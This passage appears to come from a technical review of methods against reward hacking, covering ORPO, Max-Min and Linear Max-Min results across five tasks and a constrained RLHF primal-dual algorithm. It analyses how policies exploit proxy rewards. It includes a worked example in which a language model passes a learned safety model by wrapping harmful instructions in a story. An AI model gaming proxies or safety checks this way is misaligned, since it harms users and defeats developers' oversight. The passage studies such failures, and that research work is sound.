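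In the larger environments, both papers estimate L with a classifier. A network d(s, a) receives states and actions from both policies and learns which policy produced each one by minimising

E_ref[log(1 + e^d)] + E_π[log(1 + e^(−d))],

where the second average is over the new policy's visits. The best possible d is log L, so e^d estimates the ratio, and the average of e^d − 1 over the new policy's visits estimates χ².

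A classifier that always answers "50–50" has a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. When Liu and colleagues ran the original ORPO code on the traffic task, the loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training. They concluded that the network was getting too few updates to learn the ratio. Their version makes up to 200 passes over the data in each round, which brings the loss below 0.2. Training time doubles to 10 hours for traffic and rises from 7 to 37 hours for insulin dosing.

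A loss that low means the classifier can tell the two policies apart almost every time, at least on its training data. Where only the new policy supplies examples, the data put no upper limit on the ratio, so the estimate depends on how long training lasts. Near the reference, both policies supply plenty of examples of the same states, and L is close to 1. Errors also matter less there, because an error of 0.1 in d changes a ratio of 1 by about 0.1 but a ratio of 200 by about 21. Like CPO's surrogate, the estimate is best near a policy that the algorithm has already measured, but here that policy remains the reference throughout training.

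The paper proves that the average error in L is a fixed approximation error plus a term that shrinks like n^(−1/4) with n samples, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that L lies between two fixed positive limits. This excludes the most dangerous case, a policy that visits states the reference policy never visits. The correlation constraint does not apply to those states, so the adversary can make their reward arbitrarily low and the true worst case is minus infinity.

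### Rewards built from known features

An adversary that sets the reward freely in every state can choose implausible rewards, such as a penalty for one particular speed on one stretch of road. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The adversary chooses non-negative weights θ under the same three constraints.

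To solve this, the algorithm first replaces the features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and equally large, a step known as whitening. For fixed multipliers, each weight then has its own formula:

θⱼ = max(0, qⱼ/(2λ₃)).

Here λ₃ is negative, and qⱼ is the policy's average on feature j minus the terms from the other two multipliers. The adversary therefore puts weight only on features where qⱼ is negative. The formula in the main text has an extra minus sign, which would put the weight on features where the policy does well, but the gradient formulas in the appendix have the correct sign. A numerical solver finds the multipliers.

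Whitening also changes the problem, because non-negative weights on the new features can correspond to negative weights on the original ones. It makes the weights harder to interpret too, because each new feature can mix several original ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present interpretability as a main advantage of this version, and conclude, for example, that the distance between cars is the feature most open to exploitation in traffic. Most of the weight vectors they report have a length close to 1, which suggests that the weights belong to the whitened features.

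With only three features, as in the traffic and pandemic tasks, the adversary has very little freedom. The mean and correlation constraints are two linear equations in three weights, and adding the variance constraint usually leaves at most two solutions.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used:

- In traffic, the proxy replaces journey time with speed.
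- In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In insulin dosing, the proxy counts the cost of treatment, while the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language-model task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters plays the part of the true reward.

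Each table cell gives the true reward and then the worst-case return, in standard deviations of the true reward. "ORPO+" is ORPO with the longer classifier training. The zeros for the reference follow from the formula.

| Task | Reference | ORPO | ORPO+ | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (r = 0.3) | −1,004; 0 | −666; −19,600 | −799; −13,500 | −750; −268 | −675; −11,900 |
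| Pandemic (r = 0.7) | −12.0; 0 | −12.8; −5,310,000 | −11.1; −4,460,000 | −11.0; −63 | −9.9; −682,000 |
| Insulin (r = 0.9) | −79,700; 0 | −49,700; −27.5 | −48,300; −8.8 | −48,200; −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes (r = 0.4) | 5.96; 0 | 9.10; −1.5 | 7.96; −1.1 | 8.24; −1.4 | – |
| Language model (r = 0.4) | 15.97; 0 | 16.51; −1.84 | – | 16.32; −0.10 | – |

Max-Min has a much better worst-case return than ORPO in four of the five tasks and a slightly better one in the tomato task, but its worst-case return is still negative in all five. By the method's own objective, the reference policy is better than every trained policy in the table, so none of them is guaranteed against reward hacking. All the Max-Min policies did earn more true reward than the reference policy, so in these tests the true reward was far more favorable to them than the worst one the adversary could have chosen.

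The largest numbers are also unreliable. With r = 0.3, a worst-case return of −268 implies a χ² of about 80,000, and −19,600 implies about 420 million. The pandemic figures come from 20 runs per policy. Estimates this large mostly reflect the classifier's extrapolation, so they probably rank the policies correctly but are a poor measure of how far apart the policies are.

The returns also leave out states and actions that the reference never visits. For the tomato task, the paper also counts how often each policy visits them. ORPO+ does so about three times as often as Max-Min, but both do so only a few times per 100,000 steps. When these visits are included, Max-Min does better only if the reward in those states is below about −13,500 standard deviations.

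ORPO earned more true reward than Max-Min in traffic, tomatoes and the language-model task. The comparison favours ORPO because its settings were chosen by searching for the highest true reward, which a designer could not normally see. In the language-model task, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging five small reward models, but this reached only 16.12 and had a lower worst-case return than Max-Min.

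Linear Max-Min guaranteed a positive return against the adversary it trained on, which could use only the proxy's features in the reward. Its worst-case return was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, while every other trained policy scored below zero. When the adversary could use the true reward's features instead, Linear Max-Min's worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

A separate test drew 1,000 random feature weights at each of several correlations. Max-Min had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, and the reference had the lowest average. These results are better evidence for the method than the worst-case returns for a designer who cares more about typical proxy errors than the worst possible one.

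### The correlation is unknown too

Choosing r is difficult because it is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody can write down. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose it. In their experiments, they trained policies at nine values of r, measured each policy's worst-case return at its own r, and in most cases kept the policy with the highest. But a higher r assumes a weaker adversary, which automatically raises the worst-case return of any policy that gains on the proxy. The returns are therefore not comparable across values of r, and picking the highest does not estimate the actual correlation.

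Performance depends heavily on the choice of r. Across nine values of r in the four tasks other than language modelling, Max-Min earned more true reward than the reference in only 13 of 36 settings. ORPO, with penalties matched to the same values of r, did so in 15. Setting r cautiously low did not help Max-Min, which did worse than the reference in all four tasks at r = 0.1. If the true correlation is at least 0.1, an exact solution at that setting cannot be worse than the reference, so these failures must come from the training or the estimated ratios.

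Liu and colleagues offer two replies. If people can score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour on the true reward, a designer can estimate r and use the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. The policy with a = 1 and χ² = 2 guarantees 0.2 at r = 0.8 but only 0.02 at the lower end. The interval also relies on roughly normal data, and a sample of 100 could easily miss a rare disaster.

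The second reply is to minimise the largest regret over all values of r, where regret at each r is measured against the best guaranteed value for that r. This removes the need to choose r, but they leave it to future work. For now, they suggest starting with a moderate r, because training with r between 0.3 and 0.4 held up best in the traffic and tomato tasks.

### Multipliers on learned cost models

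Safety training for language models puts the multipliers elsewhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then train the language model to score well on it while staying close to a reference model. The constrained version adds learned models of safety or other requirements. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, shift each one so that the constraint is an average score Rⱼ of at least zero. Its multiplier λⱼ is then a weight in a combined score,

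S(x, y) = helpfulness + Σⱼ λⱼ Rⱼ(x, y), for prompt x and reply y.

With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the best policy for fixed multipliers has a closed form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(S(x, y)/β).

The KL term makes this policy unique, so two policies cannot tie as they did for the docking robot. But a neural network can only approximate the formula, so practical methods use the primal-dual loop, which can oscillate. In the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, each round makes a trial update of the policy and the multipliers, then goes back and makes the real update using the result of the trial. They prove that the final policy, not just the average over rounds, converges to the optimum if the policy can be any distribution, and ends up near the optimum if it is a neural network.

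To update λⱼ, the algorithm averages Rⱼ over fresh replies from the current policy. This check avoids the stale-data problem of earlier methods, but it cannot detect errors in the learned model.

Suppose a language model can give the same harmful instructions plainly or as a story, and the reference policy is equally likely to do either. The plain version scores 2 for helpfulness and the story scores 1. The safety model scores the plain version −1.5 and the story 0.5, but people would score both −1.5. With β = 1, the loop settles at λ ≈ 1.05, where the policy tells the story 75% of the time and the safety model's average score is exactly zero. The average score people would give is −1.5 at every λ, and raising λ only produces more stories. The convergence theorem still holds, because it and its version of Slater's condition concern the learned scores.

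The KL penalty keeps the policy near familiar replies, where the safety model is more likely to be right, but it does not measure that model's error. Using a larger safety model does not fully solve the problem either. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained for long enough could exploit even the reward model they used as the true reward in their experiments.

The correlated-proxy formula suggests a stricter check, which neither paper tries. If the true safety score has mean M and standard deviation V under the reference model, the constraint would be

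M + V [ r a − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − a²) ] ≥ 0,

where a is now the policy's gain on the normalised safety model. M and V do not matter when the uncertain reward is the objective, but they do when it has to clear a fixed floor. Human ratings of a sample of the reference model's replies could supply estimates of M, V and r. The ratios in χ² would be easier to obtain than in the robot and traffic tasks, because a language model reports the probability of each reply it generates.
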